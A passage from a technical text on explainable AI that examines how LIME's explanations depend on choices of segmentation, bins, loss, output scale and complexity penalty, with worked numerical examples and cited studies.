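Single pixels are too small to explain anything, so LIME first divides an image into segments, often called superpixels, and gives each one a coefficient. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) write in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that changing the segmentation "changes the explanation problem itself". The coefficients then describe different regions of the image.

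One study trained a neural network to sort scanned documents into 16 types and explained its predictions using several ways of dividing each page into segments. Standard algorithms such as Quickshift and SLIC group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which breaks a page of text into fragments. The document-based alternatives used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, regular grids, or both. With these segments, the explanations showed that the network was relying on identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw in the dataset. The standard segments often obscured this, because a code that shares a segment with other content, or is split across several segments, has no coefficient of its own.

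Telnoff and colleagues also report more consistent explanations with document-based segments. Over repeated runs, the average rank correlation was 0.93 for text boxes and 0.43 for Quickshift. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of segments, since fewer segments mean fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples. The document's structure can't be the whole reason, because a plain four-by-four grid that ignored the text scored 0.98, and text boxes combined with a fine 30-by-10 grid scored 0.62, below the 0.79 for SLIC. The discovery of the codes is better evidence than these scores that the segmentation changes what an explanation can reveal.

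In an earlier comparison, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) used photographs of 85 malaria-infected blood cells that a network had classified correctly. They measured how much LIME's top segment overlapped with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.52 with LIME's default Quickshift settings, 0.89 with tuned Quickshift and 0.98 with another segmentation algorithm, Compact-Watershed.

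The network was the same throughout, so the spread shows how much the segmentation matters. But Compact-Watershed may not be the most faithful to the network, because Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximise agreement with the human marks, and the network may have relied on something else. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests faithfulness more directly, and the result still depends on the segmentation. LIME failed at one setting of the test with Quickshift and at another with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, but passed at both with Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects.

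The analyst must also choose how many segments to use and what to put in place of a hidden one. Hvitfeldt and colleagues default to 50 segments and a grey fill. They say there can be no hard rule for the number of segments, because the right number depends on the size of the object. Tan and colleagues show that changing the fill can change the explanation.

### Four bins or five

For tabular data, LIME uses bins in place of segments. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg explained one prediction of a linear model with ten features, using training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins per feature, the coefficients were clearly different from zero. With five bins and the same model and input, all ten were close to zero, both in theory and in 100 repeated runs.

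This happens because their formula for linear models multiplies a feature's slope by the difference between the feature's mean in the input's bin and the average of its means in the other bins. With four bins, an input value of 1 falls between 0 and 5, where the mean is 2.5. The other means are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the value falls in the middle bin, between −2 and 2. The mean there is 0 and the other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the slope. With ten bins, which the Python package offers as an option, the coefficient is 1.11 times the slope.

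This zero means only that the model's average output is the same whether the feature is in the middle bin or elsewhere. As with the zero in the running example at s = 1, the feature may still influence the model. Garreau and von Luxburg object that changing the bins shouldn't erase a meaningful feature.

Binning also determines which inputs share an explanation. Apart from sampling noise, any two inputs that fall in the same bins get identical coefficients, even if f gives them different outputs. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a bin edge can also get quite different coefficients.

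### What the user sees

Anyone who runs LIME can change most of these settings, which its documentation lists as options, but the person who receives the explanation sees little about them. For a table, the display shows the range of the bin containing the input's value, but not the edges of the other bins, although the coefficient compares the input's bin with them. For an image, the highlighted outlines show some of the segments, but not which algorithm drew them or how another algorithm would have divided the image. Neither display shows the distance measure, the kernel width or the sampling distribution.

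*A study in LIME*, a blog post on the philosophy of explainable AI, uses a photograph of a lime that a network classified as a lemon to show that different segmentations can produce substantially different explanations. It calls the segmentation an assumption hidden from the end user, and adds that an automatic method can't determine which parts of the picture the user wants explained.

*ExpLIMEable*, by Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues, presents a tool for comparing explanations. For each of six brain scans, the tool shows machine-learning specialists 36 explanations of the same prediction, computed with different segmentations and sampling methods. Clinicians get a simplified version that explains the prediction without showing the alternatives.

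## What changes when the loss changes?

The running example has so far used squared error, LIME's default. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls it the common choice. Changing the loss can reverse the sign of a coefficient even when the neighbourhood stays the same.

| Loss | Penalty at one point | What the fitted surrogate follows |
|---|---|---|
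| Squared error | (f − g)² | Averages, with large gaps counting most |
| Absolute error | The size of f − g, ignoring its sign | Medians |
| Cross-entropy | −f·ln g − (1 − f)·ln(1 − g) | Probabilities, with confident mistakes counting most |
| Gradient matching | Squared distance between the slopes of f and g | Slopes, whatever the level of the output |

Suppose f returns 0 at four sampled points and 10 at a fifth, and the surrogate must be a constant. Minimizing squared error gives the mean, 2, while minimizing absolute error gives the median, 0. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) describes squared error as highly sensitive to outliers and absolute error as more robust.

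### Squared and absolute error in the running example

In the running example, the best intercept is 0 and the best coefficient of x2 is 1 under both losses. The gap between f and the surrogate is then

x1³ − 3x1 − b1·x1 = x1·(r − b1), where r = x1² − 3.

The quantity r is the slope of the line from the origin to the graph of f at x1. It varies from point to point, and each loss summarises its values in a single number, b1.

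Squared error minimises E[x1²·(r − b1)²], so b1 is the average of r with weights x1², which is the 3s² − 3 derived earlier.

Absolute error minimises E[|x1|·|r − b1|], so b1 is the median of r with weights |x1|. Because r grows with distance from the origin, the median is the value of r at the distance m that has half of the total weight beyond it. For a Gaussian, the weight beyond m is proportional to exp(−m²/2s²), which equals 1 when m = 0. Setting it to one half gives m² = (2 ln 2)s², and therefore

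b1 = m² − 3 = (2 ln 2)s² − 3 ≈ 1.39s² − 3.

Changing the other two coefficients, the intercept and the coefficient of x2, can't reduce the absolute error, because the gap doesn't depend on x2 and is positive as often as it is negative. The loss is convex, so this solution is the global minimum.

| Width s | Coefficient of x1, squared error | Coefficient of x1, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | −2.65 |
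| 1 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 1.2 | +1.32 | −1.00 |
| 1.5 | +3.75 | +0.12 |
| 2 | +9 | +2.55 |

The two slopes have opposite signs at every width s between 1 and √(3/(2 ln 2)) (about 1.47). At s = 1.2, the mean squared error is 17.9 for the rising line and 25.7 for the falling line, but the mean absolute error is 2.61 for the rising line and 1.91 for the falling line. The falling line is closer to f over 86% of the neighbourhood's weight. Its mean squared error is higher because of the remaining 14%, where f climbs steeply.

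Statisticians usually prefer a robust loss because an outlier in a dataset may be a faulty measurement. This reason is weaker when fitting a local explanation, because every output is exactly what f returns, and a large gap between the explanation and f reflects real behaviour of the model. The case for a robust loss is somewhat stronger when the sample includes points that could not occur.

Switching from squared to absolute error has much the same effect as narrowing the neighbourhood. In the running example, it produces the same coefficient as squared error at 0.68 times the width. That factor depends on the model (it would be 0.60 for a fifth-power term), so an analyst can't convert one loss into the other without knowing f. Huber loss is a compromise between the two. It squares small gaps and counts large ones in proportion to their size, and the analyst sets the threshold between them.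 As the threshold rises, the coefficient at s = 1.2 moves continuously from −1.00 to +1.32, so some threshold makes it zero.

Bladen and colleagues compared squared and absolute error on simulated data using their method CLIQUE, which fits no surrogate. CLIQUE replaces one feature's value with a series of others and measures how much the model's prediction error grows. Its loss compares predictions with true outcomes, whereas a surrogate's loss compares the surrogate g with the model f. With both losses, the importance of one feature depended on whether another was positive. Squared error gave much larger differences in importance when that other feature was positive, and absolute error gave more stable values.

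The arithmetic would suggest this, since an error that rises from 1 to 3 gives an importance of 2 under absolute error and 8 under squared error. Bladen and colleagues conclude that CLIQUE's explanations are tied to the chosen loss. Their comparison supports the general point about large errors but gives no evidence of how often the loss changes a surrogate's signs.

### Probabilities or log-odds

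When f is a classifier, the analyst must also choose the scale on which to compare outputs. LIME fits a linear surrogate to probabilities, although a linear function can return values below 0 or above 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two alternatives. The first fits the surrogate to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. The coefficients then describe changes in log-odds, which are further removed from the model's decision. The second passes the surrogate's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, but the coefficients then no longer translate directly into changes in probability. *SLISEMAP* (2022), which builds maps of data from local surrogates, allows either approach when there are two classes.

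The probability and log-odds scales differ most when the probability is near 0 or 1. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the example of a text with two cues that support the same prediction. Removing one cue might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Around a probability of 0.5, the same fall in log-odds would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

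This compression can reverse a sign. Suppose a model reads a text containing the words A and B, and returns these probabilities as the words are removed, with log-odds in brackets:

| | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 0.999 (6.91) | 0.40 (−0.41) |
| A removed | 0.98 (3.89) | 0.60 (0.41) |

If the four points have equal weight, the least-squares coefficient of A is the average output with A minus the average without it. This coefficient is −0.09 on the probability scale, so A appears to count against the prediction, but +1.10 on the log-odds scale, where A appears to support it. The signs differ because, when B is present, adding A raises the probability by only 0.019 but the log-odds by 3.0, and only the log-odds increase is large enough to outweigh the decrease from adding A when B is absent.

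Fitting a surrogate with a sigmoid to the same four probabilities by cross-entropy gives a third answer, a coefficient of −0.70 for A. This coefficient is in log-odds, like the +1.10, but has the opposite sign. At the cross-entropy minimum, the surrogate's average probability must equal the model's, both among the points with A and among those without. The model's average is lower with A, so the coefficient must be negative.

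Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, because the two differ only by a term that doesn't involve the surrogate, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) shows. *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback-Leibler Projections* (2018) uses this divergence in place of LIME's squared error. The change matters most for confident predictions. Suppose the model returns 0.50 and the surrogate 0.54 in one case, and the model returns 0.95 and the surrogate 0.99 in another. The squared error is the same in both cases, but the divergence is about 13 times larger in the second. The squared Hellinger distance, which *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses for class probabilities, is about ten times larger in the second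 case.

Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so using them also requires a limit on how close probabilities can get to those values. Delaunay restricts probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. For the language models in that study, limits between 0.00001 and 0.001 gave identical rankings of words. The choice can matter more for a random forest, which can return exactly 1 when all its trees agree. A drop from 1 to 0.9 is then 7.0 in log-odds with a limit of 0.0001, but 2.4 with a limit of 0.01.

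### Evidence on the output scale

Delaunay isolates the effect of the output scale unusually well, using KernelSHAP. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to rows of zeros and ones that record which features are present. Its weights are chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, which divide a total among players according to a rule from game theory. Delaunay computed the explanations on both scales from the same altered texts with the same weights, so only the output scale differed.

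In one example, a model read a note about a patient with stroke symptoms and gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. The explanations on the probability and log-odds scales picked the same five words but ranked them differently. "Droop", from "facial droop", moved from fifth on the probability scale to first on the log-odds scale, while "ambulance" moved from second to fourth. The note mentions the ambulance only in a sentence that Delaunay had planted as a distraction.

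Log-odds had no consistent advantage over probabilities on 100 natural and clinical texts across six models. Each scale did slightly better when judged on that same scale, but the differences were not statistically significant. The differences were clearer when Delaunay planted a rule in the instructions and used interactions between pairs of words to recover it. Switching from probabilities to log-odds raised the recovery rate from 88% to 98% for rules that either of two code words could trigger, but lowered it from 100% to 91% for rules that needed both. Delaunay suggests a four-query test that identified the kind of rule in at least 98% of cases, but the analyst must first know which two words to test.

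Earlier work on Shapley values found that explanations also depend on which model output is explained. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the order of important features for one model changes between log-odds and probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports that the top feature can differ between the probability and the final accept-or-reject decision, and recommends explaining the output that will be used. For example, a lender estimating the probability of default would explain the probability. This advice is sensible, but it makes the choice depend on the user's purpose, and two users of the same model can have different purposes.

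Comparisons between methods can go wrong for the same reason. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires every method in a comparison to explain the same output, since methods that explain different outputs may disagree for that reason alone.

Studies that propose a new loss often change other settings too. *CLIMAX* (Nanavati and Prasad, 2023) fits local surrogates to classifiers in two ways, by squared error on log-odds and by cross-entropy. On four medical and scientific datasets, the best version used cross-entropy and gave more consistent explanations across repeated runs than LIME. But it also sampled balanced numbers of points from each class and dropped LIME's proximity weights, so the gain in stability can't be credited to the loss. The gain also concerns only sampling noise.

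### Matching slopes, and eight methods in one table

Gradient matching compares the slopes of f and g and ignores their outputs, so a surrogate that is 100 too high at every point has a loss of zero. A linear surrogate has the same slope everywhere, so the best one has the average slope of f over the neighbourhood.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) uses this loss to show that eight well-known methods all fit a linear surrogate to f and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

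| Method | How it varies the input | Loss | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Squared error | Least-squares coefficients |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | Average gradient near the input |
| Vanilla Gradients | Adds Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | Gradient matching | Gradient at the input |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | Average gradient between zero and the input, times the input |
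| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the whole input by a number approaching 1 | Gradient matching | Gradient at the input, times the input |
| LIME | Sets random features to zero, weighted by an exponential kernel | Squared error | Weighted least-squares coefficients |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error | Estimated Shapley values |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | Squared error | Fall in the output when a feature is removed |

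Han and colleagues checked the scheme by computing explanations for 100 predictions of a neural network trained on life-expectancy data, using both a standard software library and their own formulation. The two versions of each method gave very similar results.

The table simplifies in places. Its version of LIME omits the bins used by the tabular software. Occlusion fits its surrogate to the fall in f's output, while LIME and KernelSHAP fit theirs to the output itself. The table still makes disagreement between two of these methods easier to understand, since both may describe f correctly but over different neighbourhoods or under different losses. Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem about neighbourhoods.

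### Weights, or weights times inputs

The loss is written slightly differently for methods that add noise to the input than for methods that multiply the input by noise. Let ξ be a vector of zeros and ones that marks which features to keep, and let x_ξ be the input with the other features set to zero. LIME's loss is (f(x_ξ) − g(ξ))², where the surrogate g receives the zeros and ones. The alternative is (f(x_ξ) − g(x_ξ))², where g receives the same altered input as the model f.

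Take the linear model f = 3x1 − 2x2 and the input x1 = −1, x2 = 4. Keeping or removing the features gives f(x_ξ) = −3ξ1 − 8ξ2. Under LIME's form of the loss, the surrogate matches this exactly with coefficients −3 and −8, which are the model's weights times the inputs. Under the alternative, the exact match has coefficients 3 and −2, the weights themselves. Both explanations have zero error, but they disagree on the sign of x1's coefficient and on which feature matters more.

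The coefficient 3 is the rate at which the output rises with x1, while −3 is x1's contribution compared with setting x1 to zero. In the running example the input is the origin, so setting a feature to zero changes nothing, and every method in the table that multiplies by the input would give zero for both features.

Han and colleagues confirmed the pattern on a linear regression for life expectancy, again with 100 inputs. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients returned the regression's weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input returned the weights times the inputs. Han and colleagues prefer methods that recover the weights, a criterion they call model recovery.

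### When two losses agree

A different loss doesn't always mean a different explanation. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same answer in the limit of many samples, provided both use the same Gaussian around the input. C-LIME is LIME without bins, proximity weights or a complexity penalty, which is the set-up of the running example. Its coefficient for feature i is

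cov(f(a), a_i) / σ²,

where a is a random point in the neighbourhood, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and cov is the covariance. Stein's lemma turns this covariance into the average slope, which is what gradient matching gives. In the running example, both losses therefore give 3s² − 3.

This result is strong because C-LIME needs only the model's outputs, while SmoothGrad needs its gradients. It also means that SmoothGrad depends on the width, as C-LIME does. Agarwal and colleagues prove that both explanations change only gradually between neighbouring inputs at a fixed width, but this doesn't limit how much the explanations can change when the width changes.

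The agreement depends on the neighbourhood being Gaussian. If the neighbourhood is uniform with a standard deviation of 1.2, squared error gives x1 a coefficient of −0.41, as calculated earlier. The average slope depends only on the variance, so it is still 3s² − 3, or +1.32, and the two losses give coefficients with opposite signs.

The theorem also requires a model without jumps. Agarwal and colleagues state it for any function, but Stein's lemma fails for models with jumps, such as decision trees and random forests. For example, a model that returns 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise has zero slope everywhere except at the jump. Gradient matching therefore gives a coefficient of 0, while squared error over a Gaussian with s = 1 gives 0.40.

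The two methods can differ on a finite sample even where the theorem holds. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad converged with fewer points than C-LIME, though both needed far fewer than the theoretical bounds suggested.

### Adding conditions to the loss

An analyst can judge a surrogate by more than its closeness to the model f. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the squared gap between the surrogate's output and the model's. Relevance error measures how far the model's outputs are from its output at the input, across the points to which the surrogate gives the same value as it gives the input. For example, if a surrogate explains an 8% interest rate, relevance error measures how far the model's rates are from 8% for other applicants whom the surrogate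 places at 8%.

LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error in their experiments, but their own methods consistently had the lower relevance error. This is because their methods, which also minimise squared fidelity error, force the surrogate to match the model exactly at the input. They prove that, under this constraint, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, where k is the number of features used and σ here measures how tightly the sampled points cluster around the input. With five features, the factor is 32 for uniform sampling and 1.9 at σ = 2, so a low fidelity error guarantees much less about relevance in a broad neighbourhood than in a tight one.

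Explaining several outputs at once adds further consistency conditions, some of which least squares satisfies automatically. Agarwal and colleagues prove that C-LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of the explanations of the individual models. A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, which is a constant, so the coefficients for any one feature add up to zero across the classes.

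Fitting surrogates separately can also break other relations between outputs. In *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025) consider a solver that chooses two quantities subject to the limit 4x1 + 4.1x2 ≤ 10. They fitted a separate linear surrogate to each quantity as the coefficient 4.1 varied. At 4.1, the surrogates' predictions made the left side about 11.7, which exceeds the limit of 10. To discourage this, the paper adds penalties to the squared error for predictions that contradict each other or break the problem's constraints. The analyst then has to set a weight for each penalty, which determines how much accuracy is given up for consistency.

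## What changes when simplicity is measured differently?

LIME caps the number of features, but its objective works with any complexity measure Ω that grows as the surrogate gets harder to read. The table compares five common measures. Its last column covers the extreme case of correlation, where two features are exact copies in the same units.

| Measure | What it limits | What it drops | Two identical copies of a feature |
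|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of K features | Number of non-zero coefficients | The features that improve the fit least | One is enough, and either will do |
| Lasso | λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values | Small effects entirely, and part of every large one | Any split of the effect costs the same |
| Ridge | λ times the sum of the squared coefficients | Nothing, but it shrinks every effect | Each gets half the effect |
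| Tree depth | Number of yes-or-no questions before an answer | Gradual changes between thresholds | One is enough, and either will do |
| Rule length | Number of conditions in an if-then rule | Sizes of effects, and evidence against the prediction | One is enough, and either will do |

### One feature in the running example

With K = 1, the surrogate for the running example can use x1 or x2 but not both. The two features are independent and equally spread, so the better one is the one with the larger absolute coefficient.

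| Width s | Best one-feature surrogate | Squared error, no features | Squared error, one feature | Squared error, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25·x1 | 1.61 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1·x2 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1.2 | +1.32·x1 | 21.86 | 19.36 | 17.92 |

Depending on the kernel width, an analyst who reports only one feature would say that x1 lowers the output, that x2 raises it, or that x1 raises it. The one-feature limit also makes the change abrupt. Between s = 1.15 and s = 1.16, the explanation switches from x2 to x1, although without the limit the coefficient of x1 rises smoothly from 0.97 to 1.04 while that of x2 stays at 1. A reader who sees only the one-feature explanation can't tell how close the two features were.

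The explanation also depends on how the K features are chosen. The 2016 paper uses the lasso. According to its documentation, LIME's Python package defaults to forward selection when the cap is six or fewer features, repeatedly adding the feature that most improves the fit. For a larger cap, including the default of 10 for tabular data, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the highest weights.

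Ranking by weight and forward selection can disagree. Suppose 25% of the sampled points share the input's bin on feature A, which has a coefficient of 1, and 2% share its category on feature B, which has a coefficient of 2. Ranking by weight puts B first, but forward selection puts A first, because leaving out an independent feature with coefficient b and share q adds b²·q(1 − q) to the squared error, which is 0.19 for A and 0.08 for B. Raising the cap from six features to seven switches the package from one method to the other, so a feature can disappear from the explanation when the user asks for a longer list.

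The Python package also multiplies each weight by the feature's value at the input before ranking, while the manual for the R package lime describes ranking by weight alone. In the running example without bins, the input is the origin, so every product would be zero and the Python rule couldn't rank the features.

### Penalties depend on units

Now replace the cap with a lasso penalty λ|b1| on the coefficient of x1, at s = 1.2. Apart from a constant, the part of the objective that involves b1 is

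s²·(b1 − 1.32)² + λ|b1|.

The minimum is at b1 = 1.32 − λ/(2s²) until b1 reaches zero, and stays at zero for larger λ. The feature x1 therefore drops out at λ = 2 × 1.44 × 1.32, or about 3.8.

Suppose x1 is a length in centimetres, and the analyst switches to millimetres without changing the model's predictions or the neighbourhood. The coefficient becomes 0.132 per millimetre and the variance becomes 144, so the threshold for removing the feature is 2 × 144 × 0.132, or about 38. A penalty of λ = 5 removes the feature when x1 is in centimetres, but in millimetres it leaves a coefficient of 0.115, equivalent to 1.15 per centimetre. The squared error is the same in both units, but the penalty for the same effect is only a tenth as large in millimetres.

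Ridge also depends on units, although it never removes a feature. A penalty of 1.44·b1² halves the coefficient when the feature is measured in centimetres but shrinks it by only 1% when the feature is measured in millimetres. A cap on the number of features avoids this problem because changing a unit doesn't change the count.

Analysts usually rescale the features in one of several ways before applying a penalty. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted the lasso to four real datasets, dividing each feature either by its standard deviation or by its largest absolute value. They set the penalty's strength by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data held back from the fit. On the triazines dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients under the first method all had coefficients of exactly zero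 under the second. These were models of data, not surrogates for another model, but the penalty acts the same way in both.

Their analysis of features that are either 0 or 1 applies more directly to LIME. If a share q of a feature's values are ones and the features are uncorrelated, the lasso keeps an unscaled feature only when its coefficient times q(1 − q) exceeds a fixed threshold. Features in real data are rarely uncorrelated, but LIME's are, because it samples them independently. A category that matches 2% of the sampled points therefore needs a coefficient 9.6 times as large as that of a quartile bin for the lasso to keep it. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation reduces this factor to 3.1, and dividing by its variance removes it.

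Larsson and Wallin show that ridge regression needs features scaled by their standard deviation instead to remove the bias against rare categories, and that no such scaling works for the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. Removing the bias also makes the estimated coefficients noisier.

### Which of two correlated features survives

Units can also break the tie between two copies of a feature. If one copy is in centimetres and the other in millimetres, the lasso assigns the whole effect to the millimetre copy, and ridge assigns 99% of it there, because the same effect takes a smaller coefficient in millimetres.

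When features are correlated but not identical, a cap on the number of features can select one that the model doesn't use. Suppose f is the sum of two partners' incomes, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. The data also include a declared household total, which equals the sum plus an error with a variance of 0.5, and which f ignores. If the surrogate can use only one feature (K = 1), the best one uses the declared total. It accounts for 80% of the variance in f, compared with 50% for either income alone.

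With K = 2, the two incomes reproduce f exactly. Forward selection misses this solution because it has already selected the declared total, so it adds only one income and reaches 83%. Fitting all three features at once gives the declared total a coefficient of zero, so ranking by weight selects the two incomes.

Methods that keep the real correlations can credit a feature that f doesn't use but that is correlated with features it does use. Tabular LIME avoids this mistake because it samples each feature independently, which removes the correlation, but it then queries f on households whose declared total is unrelated to their incomes.

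### Trees and rules

A decision tree of depth one splits the inputs once. In the running example at s = 1, splitting at about x1 = 2.4 reduces the squared error the most. The tree then predicts 12.5 when x1 is above this threshold and −0.1 otherwise. Splitting at about x1 = −2.4 instead, with the higher prediction below the threshold, reduces the error equally.

The best one-feature linear surrogate at this width uses only x2, while the one-question tree uses only x1. The tree also has the lower squared error, 5.60 against 6.00, even if the linear surrogate is allowed to use both features. But less than 1% of the neighbourhood lies beyond the threshold, so the tree gives almost no information about inputs close to the origin.

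Deeper trees can represent interactions. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognised an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. With every segment of the image hidden except the most important one, the probability was still 77%. Revealing the second most important segment raised it only to 81%, although LIME had given that segment a coefficient of 0.3. A linear surrogate has to give the second segment the same effect whether or not the first is visible, whereas a tree can give it a small effect when the first is visible and a large one when it is hidden.

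Depth is an incomplete measure of a tree's complexity. A tree of depth five can contain 31 questions, but any one input passes through at most five of them. Depth matters more to a reader who wants to follow one prediction, while the total number of questions matters more for understanding the whole neighbourhood. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use trees with softened splits and argue that these remain interpretable because a reader can still trace a path from the root to a leaf. However, a softened split sends part of an input down each branch, so a single path no longer determines the output exactly.

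Measuring simplicity by the length of a rule gives another kind of explanation. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule that is nearly sufficient for it. For example, if a review contains "not" and "bad", the model almost always predicts that it is positive. The rule's precision is the share of sampled points satisfying it that get the same prediction as the input, and this must be at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all sampled points that satisfy it. Unlike a list of coefficients, the rule shows which other cases the explanation covers.

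The method's stated aim is to find the rule that covers the most cases at the required precision, but its algorithm searches for the shortest rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the method, uses length as a proxy for the reader's effort and notes that longer rules naturally cover fewer cases. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) confirms that the default code minimises length.

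The shortest rule isn't always the one that applies to the most people. Suppose an approved applicant owns a yacht, has a high income and has never missed a payment. "Owns a yacht" might guarantee approval but apply to only 1% of applicants, while "high income and no missed payments" might guarantee it and apply to 20%. A search for the shortest rule would return "owns a yacht".

### The price of a feature

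The objective adds a complexity penalty to the loss, but the two have different units. If f predicts a price in dollars, the squared error is in squared dollars, while the complexity might be a number of features. Adding them requires a weight that specifies how much extra error the analyst will accept to remove one feature.

The best surrogate depends on the penalty for each feature, which is not part of the model f. In the running example at s = 1.2, the first feature, x1, reduces the error by 2.51 and the second by 1.44. The best surrogate therefore uses both features if the penalty is below 1.44, only x1 if it is between 1.44 and 2.51, and neither if it is above 2.51. Recording the output in units ten times smaller multiplies both reductions by 100, so a penalty of 2 would keep both features instead of one.

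An analyst can postpone the choice by plotting the lowest error achievable at each level of complexity. This curve rules out some surrogates. At s = 1.2, it excludes the surrogate that uses only x2, whose error of 20.42 is higher than the 19.36 for x1 alone. It doesn't settle whether to use one feature with an error of 19.36 or two with an error of 17.92, because the first is simpler and the second has a lower error. At s = 1, the curve shows that adding x1 to x2 doesn't reduce the error. Changing the loss or the neighbourhood produces a different curve.

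A fixed penalty per feature can't select every point on the curve of error against number of features. Suppose f is income minus spending, where both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The error is 0.20 with no features, 0.19 with one and 0 with both. To select exactly one feature, the penalty would have to be below 0.01, so that one feature is better than none, and above 0.19, so that one is better than two, which is impossible. A cap of K = 1 does select one feature, but the resulting surrogate accounts for only 5% of the variance in f.

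A more flexible surrogate may also be more accurate, but it is harder to understand. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the linear surrogate with a spline made of joined straight pieces, and limited the number of pieces and how many features could interact. Its error was on average 32% lower than that of LEMON, which uses similar sampling but a linear surrogate. For a random forest on the wine data at a width of 0.1, the error fell from 0.018 to 0.005, but for the neural network it rose from 0.007 to 0.008. These figures measure the change in accuracy, not whether it justifies giving readers a more complex surrogate.

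### Is there an objective measure of simplicity?

Counting features assumes a list of features to count. If the analyst adds h = x1³ − 3x1 to the list for the running example, the surrogate h + x2 matches f exactly at every width with two features. If the list includes f's own output, one feature is enough, but the explanation is empty. Less extreme choices come up in practice, such as whether a debt-to-income ratio counts as one feature or two.

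Kolmogorov complexity, written K(g), measures how complex a function g is by counting the bits in the smallest computer program that reproduces g's outputs. This measure needs no list of features, and it can be used to compare a linear model with a tree. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses it to define the lowest error achievable with a program of at most k bits, and the fewest bits needed to keep the error below δ. Both quantities describe the same trade-off between error and program length, and someone still has to choose k or δ.

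The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for x1³ − 3x1 makes f very short. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal languages, there is a constant c such that

|K₁(g) − K₂(g)| ≤ c for every function g.

The lengths of the shortest programs for g in two languages differ by at most a constant, because a program in one language will run in the other if it comes with an interpreter, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on g. Rao notes that the constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but explanations are supposed to be simple. A list of ten coefficients might take 200 bits, while an interpreter can easily take thousands, so two languages can still rank a pair of short explanations in opposite orders without contradicting the theorem.

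Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning no algorithm can find it for every function. Rao therefore estimates it for particular kinds of surrogate, giving on the order of n log n bits for a linear model with n features and T log T bits for a tree with T nodes. These estimates describe how complexity grows with the size of the surrogate but leave out constant factors, so we can't use them to tell whether a linear model with five coefficients is simpler than a tree with seven nodes.

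Under Rao's "complexity gap" theorem, an explanation with sufficiently lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, since two functions that agree everywhere are the same function and have the same complexity. The theorem doesn't limit how small or rare the differences are.

Two further results don't help in choosing a local explanation, although they seem more useful. One shows that each extra bit eventually reduces the error by no more than the bit before. Rao takes this as support for choosing the simplest explanation with acceptable error. For a model of finite complexity, however, the result is trivially true once the explanation is as complex as the model, because the error is then zero and stays there, and the result implies nothing about explanations short enough to read.

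According to the other result, for models whose output changes at a limited rate, the bits needed for a local explanation grow only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's radius. The proof divides a large neighbourhood into small regions and uses a constant for each, but it omits the bits needed to store those constants. The argument works only when the neighbourhood is so small that one constant suffices, and an explanation of that kind uses no features.

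Even in a fixed language, what counts as simple can still depend on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that machine-learning practitioners may understand a small Bayesian network, while other people may prefer a few weighted features. Simplicity is therefore partly a question about people, which experiments can address.

### Do simpler explanations help people?

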